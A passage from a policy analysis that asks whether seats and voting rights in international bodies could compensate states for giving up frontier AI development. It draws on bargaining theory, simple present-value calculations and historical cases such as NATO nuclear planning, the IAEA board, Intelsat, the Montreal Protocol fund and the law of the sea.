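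African governments clearly value a seat with a veto more than one without, though it is less clear that they doubt American sincerity. The chair of the African Union's Commission has asked for the veto "as long as it exists", according to *تصحيح ظلم تاريخي.. أفريقيا تطالب بمقعدين دائمين بمجلس الأمن الدولي*, a report by the Egyptian news outlet El Balad. This suggests that African governments might accept seats without a veto if no other member had a veto, so equal rank may matter more to them than the power to block decisions.

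Refusing to give African states a veto doesn't prove that Washington was insincere about wanting them to have more influence. New vetoes could block sanctions or peacekeeping missions that it wants, and even a sincere government may find that risk too great.

The case is also an imperfect test of compensation. The United States asked for no sacrifice comparable to forgoing frontier AI, and African states already had three rotating seats on the Council. They had little to lose by holding out for a better offer. A government under pressure to sign an AI agreement might settle for less, though it would also have more to lose if the seat gave it no real influence.

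### Decision rules for a US-led AI project

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers how much say American allies would get in a joint project to build frontier AI. It compares consensus, majority voting with one vote per state, and votes weighted by financial contribution.

Belfield thinks Washington is unlikely to choose any of these, because each could lead to deadlock or let others outvote it. He expects the United States to make the main decisions and to notify or consult its partners without giving them explicit decision rights. This is one researcher's prediction from 2024. But the partners he has in mind would contribute money, chips, researchers and electricity, and if even they were only notified or consulted, a state that offered only restraint would be unlikely to get a veto.

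The partners would still have some influence, because they could settle terms before joining, raise concerns during the project and leave if they disliked how it was going. Belfield adds that allies could threaten to build a rival project, since the Netherlands and East Asia have essential parts of the chip supply chain. He considers this a weak alternative, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. A recipient that contributes only restraint could threaten to resume frontier development, which would worry Washington only if the recipient had a realistic chance of succeeding.

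Belfield contrasts his proposal with the Manhattan Project, to which Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists. The United States kept them out of decisions and denied them access to the atomic bomb after the war. Britain's one formal right came from the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the British and American governments promised not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. Britain gave up that right in 1948.

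Engineers might be able to build a veto into the hardware. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, which he compares to distributing a veto. A leading state could not bypass this lock with a phone call. But the technology still needs development. A state that controls chip production could also make chips without the lock, so the recipient would need inspectors who could find them.

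## Whether a seat keeps its value when power shifts

Even a veto built into chips works only while the leading state keeps using those chips. A government that intends to respect a recipient's vote may be so far ahead ten years later that it no longer needs the recipient's agreement. A recipient therefore has to judge both whether the offer is sincere today and what the seat will be worth after the balance of power has changed.

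### Promises by a state that is getting stronger

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines why states fight when some settlement would leave both better off. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a state that expects to grow stronger can't reliably promise not to use that strength later. In Fearon's model, the declining state may attack because it expects a worse peace later, even though both states know each other's strength and aims.

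Fearon gives the example of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. Whatever Saddam Hussein intended, less competition among oil sellers would have raised prices. Similarly, each country that gives up frontier AI leaves fewer possible suppliers, and those that remain can charge more or attach stricter conditions, however friendly their governments were when they signed the agreement.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out that a rising state can credibly promise at most what would remain after it had taken all it could get on its own. The bargain fails if this is less than the other state could secure by acting now.

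Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is worth 10 a year to a leading state and a recipient together, for ten years. If both build it, each gets 4 a year and competition wastes the other 2. If the recipient stops, they could split the 10 equally and both be better off. But after a year without a programme, the recipient would be so far behind that the leading state could get 9 of the 10 without the recipient's cooperation, so no promise of more than 1 a year would be credible from then on. Even if the leading state handed over the whole 10 in the first year, the recipient could count on only 19 over the ten years, ignoring interest. The recipient would therefore refuse to stop, because its own programme would bring it 40.

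A large payment at signing would solve this. The recipient could accept 31 at once and 1 a year for the next nine years, for a total of 40, and the leading state would keep 60. This is impossible in Powell's model, where a state can't give away more than the current year's gains, but a rich government can borrow. The leading state would then face a commitment problem too, since a recipient that already had most of the money might restart its programme.

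Fearon and Powell wrote about war, but most recipients' only options are to build frontier AI themselves or turn to a rival supplier. Force is a more realistic concern between the United States and China. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to them and other states in the AI race, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

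### Giving up the means to enforce the bargain

Power usually shifts for reasons outside an agreement, such as economic growth. An agreement to forgo frontier AI itself shifts power, because the recipient gives up the programme that made the leading state want a deal. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finnish government refused largely because it expected him to use the islands to press for more concessions, and war followed.

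A recipient's threat to resume frontier development is strongest on the day it signs and weakens as chips age and researchers leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If China stopped for three years while the United States continued at the same pace, the gap would grow to more than three and a half years. China could close part of the gap quickly by copying methods others had already tested, but its threat to resume would still be much weaker.

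The gap could grow faster if AI systems took over much of the work of AI research. If that doubled the leading state's pace, a three-year pause would put the recipient six years further behind, measured by today's rate of progress. The effect could be much smaller. If writing code takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long as before, so research is less than twice as fast. Experiments still need computing time, and new chip factories take years to build. A recipient with access to good models could use them in its own research if it restarted.

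New data centres can change the balance of power quickly even without faster research. Finke cites figures showing that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months, and that the fastest frontier site so far took about four. A member of an AI body that met once a year could become much more powerful between two meetings.

### The present value of a yearly benefit

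The yearly loss risk (h) is the probability per year that a benefit, once real, is withdrawn or becomes worthless. If the benefit is worth v a year and the recipient discounts future income at a rate r, its present value is:

present value = v / (r + h)

A seat that brings in benefits worth 10 a year, starting a year from now, is worth 10 / 0.05 = 200 at a 5% discount rate if it can never be lost. If the first year's benefit is certain but the seat then has a 25% chance of being lost each year, it is worth 10 / (0.05 + 0.25), or about 33. It would have to bring in 60 a year to be worth 200 again.

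The risk may rise over time rather than stay constant, because a leading state has less reason to ignore a recipient that could still restart its programme. If the first three payments were certain and the risk then rose to 50% a year, the seat would be worth about 35. That is similar to the total under constant risk, but nearly all of it comes in the first few years.

The same formula can compare a seat with material benefits. The risks and the rate of ageing in this table are invented, and r is again 5%.

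| Benefit | Yearly loss | Present value | How the recipient could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat worth 10 a year | 25% risk | 33 | The leading state leaves or decides elsewhere |
| Model access worth 10 a year | 25% risk | 33 | The provider cuts it off |
| Delivered chips, worth 10 in the first year | Value falls by 30% a year | 29 | They age, and the supplier may refuse repairs or updates |
| Cash of 33 at signing | None | 33 | The government wastes it, or leaves it where the leading state can freeze it |

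Cash at signing is the safest form of compensation. Chips are the next safest, although their present value is slightly lower than the seat's. They would provide about 22 over the first three years almost regardless of politics, whereas the seat has a 44% chance of ending before its third payment. A government that can't tolerate a bad outcome might therefore prefer the chips to the seat.

Revocable access is probably the least safe, since a provider can end it in a day. But the recipient would notice at once, and the provider would lose a customer. A seat, by contrast, can become worthless while the recipient's delegate still attends every meeting. A seat may also gain value if AI becomes more important. If a working seat's value grew by 10% a year, the seat would be worth about 44 despite the 25% risk.

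### How often states leave organisations

Past exits from international organisations give a first idea of h. *Exit from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) covers both voluntary withdrawals and forced suspensions. On the Cambridge Blog, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report close to 500 exits since 1914 among 198 states and 534 organisations, and say that exits have not become more common.

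That is four or five exits a year. If there were 2,000 memberships in an average year, which is a deliberately low guess, each would have about a 0.2% chance of ending that year. A seat that yields 10 a year would then be worth about 190. The 25% in the table may therefore look far too pessimistic, but a count of formal exits leaves out cases where a powerful member stays and takes its decisions elsewhere. A recipient also has to worry mostly about one member, the leading state.

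On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 35 organisations outside the UN and 31 UN entities. The 66 include the UN climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Renewable Energy Agency, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. For the UN entities, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law allows.

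The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says the United States withdrew from the organisations because they no longer serve American interests. A note from the American Society of International Law adds that reviews of other bodies were continuing.

Sixty-six departures in one day are a lot compared with 500 in over a century, but the two counts aren't fully comparable because some of the 66, such as the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are offices that no country joins as a member. The memorandum does not list the Security Council, the IMF or the World Bank. Many of the bodies it does list advise, study or coordinate, and an AI body that only did the same would look more like them than like the IMF. The climate convention is on the list even though the Senate approved it in 1992, so ratification offers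 only limited protection against withdrawal.

When the United States leaves an institution, the other members keep their seats, but a country that accepted a seat in order to influence American AI companies would have little use for it afterwards.

### When institutions change to fit new powers

A leading state can also threaten to leave unless the rules change. In the 1980s the United States objected that it paid the largest share of UNESCO's budget while countries friendly to the Soviet bloc often outvoted it. *Renegotiating the World Order* (Lipscy 2017) recounts that Washington demanded that decisions require major contributors' support, and left when it didn't get this. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development, the United States did get voting rules changed in its favour by threatening to withdraw funding, Lipscy says in a Stanford News interview, *Stanford scholar examines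 how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*.

Lipscy argues that these threats work where states have good alternatives. Any rich country can give development aid by itself or set up another bank, so an aid organisation has to satisfy its powerful members or lose them. The IMF is harder to replace because handling a financial crisis takes a lot of money, sensitive information and broad political cover, so members have to stay even if they think it unfair.

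The World Bank and the IMF are a good test because they have the same members and similar internal rules. Lipscy's article *Explaining Institutional Change* finds that bargaining over influence went very differently in the two. In the early 1980s Japan, by then the world's second-largest economy, ranked only fifth in IMF votes. It campaigned for more influence in both organisations and threatened to withhold money, and the World Bank gave it what it wanted much sooner.

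Formal seats can also last long after the power that justified them has declined relative to other states. Britain and France still have permanent seats on the Security Council while Japan has none, even though Japan has outranked both on one common index of national capability since about the 1970s. Britain and France can each veto any change to that arrangement. A recipient would want a similar right to block changes to its own seat, though this would not stop a leading state from withdrawing.

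Kruck (2020) warns that institutions adjust differently from one issue to another, so these cases are only a rough guide to AI. In Lipscy's terms, a seat's value depends largely on what the AI body does. If the body sets testing rules, renegotiation would favour a leading state, which can write its own, over a recipient that has closed its frontier programme and has few alternatives. Checking that no country is secretly training a frontier model is much harder to do alone, so a seat on a body that does this should keep its value better.

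States may also join an institution that they expect to treat them badly. In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber argues that powerful states can go ahead without others and leave those that stay out worse off than before. His *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* uses the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) as an example. Once the United States and Canada had their own trade agreement, Mexico risked losing business by staying outside. Joining could be better for Mexico than exclusion but still worse than having no agreement. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praises Gruber's insight into why states join but disputes his explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

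If Gruber is right, a country's signature doesn't show that it expects its seat to last. A country that signs to avoid losing access to chips may stay even after its votes stop affecting decisions, and a leading state that knows this has little reason to keep taking its views into account.

### Limits on the leading state and restraint in stages

Fearon suggests that a rising state can reassure others by limiting its own growth or by handing over some of the sources of its power. In European balance-of-power politics, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. For AI, the equivalent would be sharing chips and know-how, which would also make it easier for states that agreed to forgo frontier AI to cheat. A limit on the leading state's own training runs would slow the shift in power without that drawback.

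Finke considers such a limit, a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and assumes that NATO members and China would all sign. AI would still improve through better data and algorithms, but the cap would restrain the leaders as well.

Recipients could also give up their programmes in stages. A country might first accept a cap on its training runs, then move its surplus chips abroad, and finally close its frontier programme, receiving compensation before each stage. If the leading state ignored the country's votes, the country could decline to complete the remaining stages.

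The theory gives some support to this. Powell describes Fearon's earlier result on two states bargaining over land that also affects their military strength. The states never fight if each small concession shifts the odds of winning only slightly, but a concession that shifts the odds abruptly, such as giving up a mountain pass, can lead to war. In Powell's version, if war would destroy 10% of what the states are fighting over, one concession has to shift the odds by at least 11 percentage points to make war certain.

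But in the peaceful version, the stronger state keeps asking for a little more, each time demanding the most the weaker state will accept. Carrying out an agreement in stages can therefore preserve it while the recipient's share of the benefits shrinks. Closing the programme may be the equivalent of the mountain pass, because a research team is hard to reassemble once it scatters. The recipient should therefore get the largest payment before the programme closes.

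### Exit and restart

Exit clauses let a state leave an agreement legally, which protects its reputation. In *Insuring the Weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024) argue that weaker states ask for either a veto or a right to leave, and find that founding treaties tend to use one as a substitute for the other. Daßler and colleagues found in an earlier working paper on organisations created between 1945 and 2014 that exit clauses are more common where members can be outvoted than where decisions are unanimous. This fits their argument but doesn't show that the clauses protect weak members in practice.

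In the model, the majority can adopt policies that help itself and harm weak states. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a weak state. If the state can't leave, the majority might impose a policy that leaves it 25 worse off. If it can leave freely, the majority has to keep that loss below 10 or the state will leave.

This works because leaving returns the state to where it started. A state that has forgone frontier AI for five years would have fallen behind. If leaving now put it 15 below its starting point, it would stay until its losses from the majority's policies reached 25, and its exit right would protect it no better than having no such right.

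For an exit right to be useful, a state therefore needs some capacity to restart AI development. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods across 86 agreements in earlier research. Four months would suit a country that already has a site and a team. A country without them might need a year or more, and companies in the leading state could refuse to sell it chips.

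A recipient could keep a data centre for running finished models and a research group for safety testing, with inspectors to check that neither trains a frontier model. The leading state would get weaker restraint, since the recipient could restart frontier training sooner. But the recipient would also lose less, so C would be lower and the leading state should provide less compensation.

Exit clauses help leading states to leave too. The United States used one in 2002 to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date but let a party leave if "extraordinary events" jeopardised its supreme interests. An AI agreement could let recipients leave at short notice but require leading states to give long notice and keep paying until it runs out. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

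Finke's proposed agreement would last five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A recipient would have real influence if raising the cap required its consent. But Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide if full agreement looks too unlikely. A recipient outside that group would then have no say on whether to raise the cap, the most important decision under the agreement.

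### Assets that a third party holds

The forfeitable deposit that could prove a leading state's sincerity could also insure the recipient against losing its seat later. For the seat worth 10 a year with a 25% yearly risk of loss, a deposit of 200 that the recipient receives on losing the seat has a present value of 0.25 × 200 / 0.30, or about 167. Adding the seat's own present value of 33 restores the full 200.

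The deposit would compensate the recipient even if it didn't deter the leading state. Deterrence would weaken over time if AI made the leading state so rich that 200 no longer mattered to it. Shares in AI companies would keep pace with that wealth better than cash, but the leading state could change the laws that govern those companies. The arrangement also needs a custodian that can resist pressure from the leading state, and few countries could promise that for decades.

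### When the leading state still needs the recipient

The most hopeful argument that seats will keep their value is that leading states will continue to depend on other countries. A state's vote is safer when the state can still withhold something important after signing. Examples include Taiwan's chip factories, Dutch chip-making machines, India's large market, and other countries' minerals, electricity and land for data centres.

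Some of these kinds of dependence may last longer than others. Both leading states are paying for chip factories at home, and a company can build its next data centre in another country if electricity becomes too expensive or the host country demands too much. India's market is harder to replace, though India would hurt its own businesses by closing it to American models.

Enforcement may give smaller countries the most durable influence. Malaysia's customs officers have to check shipments every year, and a leading state can't do that without Malaysia's permission. If frontier AI becomes cheaper to build, more countries will need monitoring, and cooperation on enforcement will become more valuable. A recipient that provides inspections could suspend them when the leading state ignores its vote, even if it has no frontier programme of its own.

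## Past bargains that combined seats with goods

West Germany got a seat in NATO's nuclear planning in 1966, and Germany still has it. The seat took the place of a share in a jointly owned nuclear force, so this may be the closest any government has come to accepting a say in decisions instead of hardware. States also gave something up in the bargains over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the satellite organisation Intelsat, the ozone treaty and the law of the sea. In return they usually received both a say in decisions and material benefits, which makes it hard to tell which persuaded them.

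### West Germany and NATO's nuclear planning

By 1960 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, all in American custody. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) recounts that Washington and Moscow both worried that West Germany would want its own. The United States therefore proposed a Multilateral Force (MLF), a NATO nuclear force with multinational crews. It would have given West Germany a larger part in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own.

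France opposed the Multilateral Force (MLF), Britain had doubts, and the Soviet Union said it would sign a non-proliferation treaty only if Washington dropped the plan. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, suggested a committee in which allies would help plan how NATO might use nuclear weapons. American officials called the committee the "software" solution and the MLF the "hardware" one.

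In September 1966 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard told President Johnson that nobody expected hardware any longer, so long as Germans knew "which voice they would have in nuclear strategy". NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group that December. According to Alberque, the United States, Britain and West Germany had permanent seats in it. NATO says defence ministers from only seven countries attended the group's first meeting in April 1967, so the seat also gave West Germany some rank within the alliance.

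West Germany gave up less than this suggests. It had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. The United States meant to keep its veto over firing the MLF's weapons, so West Germany would not have controlled them. The MLF was also close to collapse when Erhard accepted a seat instead, so he was giving up something he was unlikely to get. West German forces kept aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads in a war, and in the treaty talks the Soviet foreign minister accepted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would cover only the warheads.

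The seat probably removed one of West Germany's objections to the treaty but left others in place. In January 1967, West German diplomats asked the Americans 12 detailed questions, including whether the treaty would let a united Europe have nuclear weapons. NATO allies then spent many months arguing over who would inspect their civilian nuclear plants. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, but West Germany signed only in November 1969, after Willy Brandt's new government took office, and ratified in 1975.

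Other scholars give more weight to West Germany's dependence on American protection. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* argues from West German history between 1954 and 1969 that security guarantees may not be enough, and that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. Alexander Lanoszka thinks American coercion mattered less than people assume. According to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*, he holds that conventional forces stationed on an ally's territory reassure it, and that the ally's economic or technological dependence does more to stop a weapons programme. The two disagree about threats, but on either account West Germany had strong reasons for restraint besides its seat. More than 200,000 American troops were stationed there at the time.

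Alberque worked on arms control at NATO and was answering a Russian accusation that the alliance's nuclear arrangements break the treaty, so he had a reason to stress how widely governments had accepted them. But he relies largely on declassified records, and Erhard's remark, made about two months before he lost office, is direct evidence that at least one leader linked giving up hardware to gaining a voice.

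West German restraint could also help Washington open arms talks with Moscow. Lawrence Weiler, a former American arms control official, said in an Arms Control Association interview that Moscow would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until it knew what West Germany's nuclear future would be. The United States therefore had reason to offer West Germany a good deal in return for restraint.

The arrangement has lasted about 60 years. The American president still decides whether to use American weapons, so Germany takes part in planning but has no vote on firing them. The seat may have kept some value partly because the United States needs allied bases and aircraft for the weapons it keeps in Europe.

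### Nuclear technology and board seats

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear plants. In return, the treaty recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promised them cooperation in developing it. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate on disarmament.

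The treaty doesn't promise any state a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The Board appoints the agency's head, makes recommendations on the budget and approves inspection agreements, according to the Arms Control Association.

Developing countries had wanted more seats since before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) quotes an Indian delegate who warned in 1956 that control of the Board by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. In 1957 many African and Middle Eastern governments thought they had an informal promise of a second elected seat, but their candidate, Morocco, lost. In 1961 the members agreed to add two seats to the Board, but at the same conference they again elected no African country. The Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which a few members called "second-class membership".

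The new treaty gave these countries a stronger case. Within three months after the treaty opened for signature, a conference of non-nuclear states asked for a Board that better represented developing countries. Governments then argued for two years over how many seats to add and who should get them. In 1970 the agency's members approved a Western-backed plan by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions.

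| | Board from 1963 | Board from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Seats for states that the outgoing Board chose, mainly for advanced nuclear technology or uranium production | 13 | 12 |
| Seats for states that all members elected | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 25 | 34 |
| Elected share | 48% | 65% |

Africa became a separate region with at least four elected seats. West Germany and Italy joined the group of technologically advanced members, so rich countries gained from the reform too.

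Evidence that these seats brought states into the treaty is hard to find. Soviet delegates warned that upsetting the Board's political balance might discourage some governments from joining, but they were also defending Eastern Europe's share of the seats. Most non-nuclear states probably had stronger reasons to join, such as keeping nuclear weapons out of neighbouring countries.

The agency also gave seats to states that had promised no restraint. India had refused to sign the treaty but held one of the seats for advanced countries when it tested a nuclear device in May 1974. India and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, yet they are on the Board for 2025–26, according to the IAEA (2025). A government that wanted a seat could improve its chances more by building up its nuclear industry than by promising not to build a bomb.

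Kazakhstan, by contrast, gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s but could not serve on the IAEA's Board, because it belonged to none of the regional groups whose members are eligible. The Arms Control Association reports that the IAEA's General Conference later adopted a Kazakh resolution on the problem by 99 votes to 2. Kazakhstan's deputy foreign minister called it a step towards "restoring justice".

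Some of the promised nuclear technology also helps a country make weapons. India produced the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The treaty has been in force since 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Progress on Board seats has been slower. In 1998 South Africa, speaking for developing countries and China, still complained of under-representation, according to the IAEA's *Excerpt from the Record of the Board's 955th Meeting* (1998). The IAEA's members adopted a further enlargement of the Board in 1999, but Mayhew reports that by 2026 it had not entered into force because it lacked the required acceptance by two-thirds of members. Developing countries may have lost bargaining power when they made their restraint permanent. Some of the delay is probably due to neglect, since many governments have never got round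 to accepting the amendment.

### Intelsat and the European rocket

Intelsat began in August 1964 as a single worldwide system for commercial satellite communications. Members owned shares and had votes in proportion to them. Comsat, the American company that managed the system, started with 61% of the votes. The other members received telephone and television links through satellites they could not yet have launched themselves.

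Intelsat's members gave up some freedom to compete with it. They had accepted the idea of a single global system, and the permanent agreement of 1973 required them to consult Intelsat before setting up a separate international network that might harm it economically. The agreement also limited any one member to 40% of the votes, which reduced American control.

Satellite service was probably the main reason to join, although votes gave members some say over prices and contracts. The United States could have built a system without most of the other members, so a country that stayed out risked worse communications and no influence. This resembles Gruber's account of Mexico and NAFTA, in which joining was better than being left out, even if neither was ideal.

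France and West Germany wanted to build satellites as well as use them. After their friendship treaty of 1963, they developed their own communications satellite, Symphonie, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* put its capacity at two television channels or several hundred telephone channels, which was small by later standards.

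Europe's own rocket programme was failing, so the two governments had to ask the United States to launch their Symphonie satellites. By the usual account, the United States agreed only on condition that Symphonie remain experimental and not compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments approved the Ariane rocket in July 1973, and American rockets launched the two Symphonie satellites in 1974 and 1975.

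Hubert Curien, who headed the French and European space agencies, thought the project helped lead to Ariane. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* quotes him as saying that having a European rocket "avoided having to rely on others to orbit our own satellites". Curien had led the programme, and the company that published this history benefited from it.

The CIA paper explains the decision to build Symphonie more broadly, as a mixture of technological, economic, political and prestige motives, with a strong desire to improve Europe's position against the American aerospace industry. France had already launched a small satellite with its own rocket in 1965. Europe might therefore have built Ariane even if Washington had launched Symphonie without conditions, though the conditions made it easier to argue for Ariane.

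The bargain held for about a decade before regional and private competitors weakened it. Europe's regional satellite organisation, Eutelsat, launched its first satellite on an Ariane rocket in 1983. Intelsat also became a customer, and a contract announced in 2013 would bring the number of satellites Arianespace had launched for it to 54 (Arianespace, 2013).

Chips could serve the same purpose in an agreement on frontier AI as American rocket launches did in the case of Intelsat. A leading state that controls an essential input can enforce restraint for a while by attaching conditions to its supply, but those conditions also give other countries a reason to produce the input themselves. France and West Germany still had that reason despite their votes in Intelsat, because the votes gave them no control over American launches.

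### The ozone fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to cut their use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including gases then common in refrigerators. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but India and China refused to join. Both expected to need far more refrigerators as they grew richer, and substitutes for the old gases cost more.

In London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund. It pays developing countries' "incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the protocol (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). For example, the fund can pay for the new equipment a refrigerator factory needs to switch to a safer gas. The fund was designed to cover roughly C, which in this case is what each country loses by complying.

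Developing countries also got a strong say in how the fund spends its money. The executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group, so either group can block it. Several donors would have preferred to let the World Bank handle the money, because they had most of the votes there.

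China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991. India followed on 19 June 1992, according to Chronicle India's *Ratification of Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*. The money and the committee seats became available at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the timing which mattered more. But the donors had promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as India and China joined. They made no similar promise of extra seats, which suggests that they expected money to attract these countries more than seats would.

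In *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Pfluger (2010) traces the protocol's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and rules for sharing substitute technology. As the title suggests, he doubts that other agreements can copy it. One reason for caution is that the protocol also restricted trade. Members could not buy the controlled chemicals from non-members, and the ban later extended to some products containing them, so a Chinese refrigerator maker that wanted to export had good reason to hope its government would join. Large chemical companies were also moving to substitutes, which would have made the old gases harder to buy.

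The committee probably made the promise of money more believable. Countries would be applying to the fund for many years and had reason to fear that donors would reject their projects or add new conditions. Holding half the committee's seats let them resist this. A vote on the rules of a shared computing pool would make promised access to the pool more believable in the same way.

This arrangement works without giving any country a permanent seat. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/19* (2024) lists China but not India among the seven developing-country members, and *Decision XXXVII/19* (2025) lists India but not China. Each can accept a year without a seat because countries with similar interests still hold half of the committee. In an AI agreement, recipients would find a year without a seat harder to accept if their interests differed or if they valued the seat mainly for status.

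The fund has lasted more than 35 years, and 197 parties have ratified every amendment to the protocol except the newest, which has 169 ratifications. In 2023 governments agreed on the largest contribution so far, just under $1 billion for three years, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. That is about $330 million a year for all developing countries together, or 7% to 11% of the cost of building one pool of 100,000 H100 chips. The fund's success may depend on how little it costs to give up an old refrigerant compared with giving up frontier AI.

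### Seabed seats without the technology

States that joined the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave up any right to mine metals on the deep ocean floor, beyond any country's waters, without permission from a new International Seabed Authority. Developing countries were to get seats in the Authority, a share of the proceeds, and mining technology, which private companies would have to transfer to them and to the Authority's own mining company.

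President Reagan refused to sign the convention, partly because of the compulsory transfers, and other industrial countries stayed out too. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified it, almost all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). The right to other countries' technology was worth very little while the countries that had the technology stayed out.

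Governments rewrote the bargain that month in the 1994 agreement, which ended compulsory technology transfer and removed all limits on production (UNCLOS Debate, *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had*). Some material help survived, at least on paper, because the text still includes a section on economic assistance (Centre for International Law, *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*, 1994).

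Developing countries kept their seats but had to share more of the power. The Authority's council is divided into chambers for states with different interests, including one for developing countries. A major decision needs two-thirds of the whole council and fails if most members of any one chamber oppose it, so a small group of industrial states can block it. The United States would have a guaranteed seat if it joined. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS*, which collects critics' arguments, says the rules in effect guarantee seats for Russia, China and India too.

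No developing country voted against the agreement, though seven states abstained. This is weak evidence that developing countries were willing to accept seats in place of technology. By 1994 the technology clause had produced nothing in 12 years, and low metal prices had made seabed mining unattractive, so they were giving up a promise that hardly anyone expected to be kept. In return they got a convention that more rich countries would join, with benefits for shipping and fishing that were unrelated to mining. Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joined within about three years.

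The agreement is better evidence of what persuades the countries that would have to provide the goods. They stayed out when the rules required them to hand over technology, and most joined once they could block decisions they disliked. A leading AI state might likewise stay out of an agreement that gave recipients a majority and a right to its models.

The United States is the main exception. It signed the 1994 agreement on 29 July of that year, subject to ratification, according to the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994). The Senate has never approved it. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 agreement removed the most odious parts of UNCLOS* quotes supporters who argue that nobody could impose a substantive obligation on the United States without its consent. Critics object that American mining companies would need approval from other governments. In April 2025 President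 Trump ordered faster permits for seabed mining under American law, without going through the Authority. Member states have kept their seats for over 30 years, but they can't use them to stop a powerful country that never joined.

### An extra African chair at the IMF

The IMF's executive board gained a twenty-fifth seat in November 2024, the third for Sub-Saharan Africa. Creating the seat required 85% of the votes, according to Business Today NG's *IMF expands Executive Board to 25*, so the United States could have blocked it. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said it would make the board more inclusive and reflect the region's role in the world economy, MyJoyOnline reports.

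The new chair gave the region a third IMF director but no more votes. Each director casts the votes of the countries in his or her group, so the region's votes are now divided among the three. In 2023, members had also agreed to raise every country's financial quota by the same proportion, which left voting shares unchanged. According to *Ivory Coast Gains Key IMF Seat as Sub-Saharan Africa Expands Influence*, Africa's 54 countries have 6.5% of the votes and 18% of the world's population.

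A chair without extra votes can still be useful. Each director represents about 15 countries instead of 22 or 23, and if the region's 45 countries took equal two-year turns, each would get a turn every 30 years instead of every 45. More frequent turns could matter, since Luongo found that IMF directors joined loan negotiations more often when the African borrower had a national on the board.

The chair could also be a first step toward changing quota shares. In the IMF's *Press Release No. 24/396* (2024), members welcomed the chair and acknowledged the "urgency and importance" of making quota shares reflect the world economy. But they left that change for later negotiations, and other countries would lose votes under it.

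African governments gave up nothing for the seat, so the case can't show what a state would give up to get one. It does show that leading states will sometimes grant such a seat without asking for anything in return, when doing so doesn't affect their own votes. A state that has seen this has little reason to accept the same kind of seat as compensation for forgoing frontier AI.

### Reading the cases together

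The fifth column of the table is the least certain, because it depends on what governments would have done under a different offer.

| Bargain | What states gave up | Voice | Goods | What probably persuaded them | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO nuclear planning | Jointly owned nuclear weapons, then any of their own | A permanent seat for West Germany in planning | American protection, shared delivery systems | Mainly protection, with help from the seat | About 60 years |
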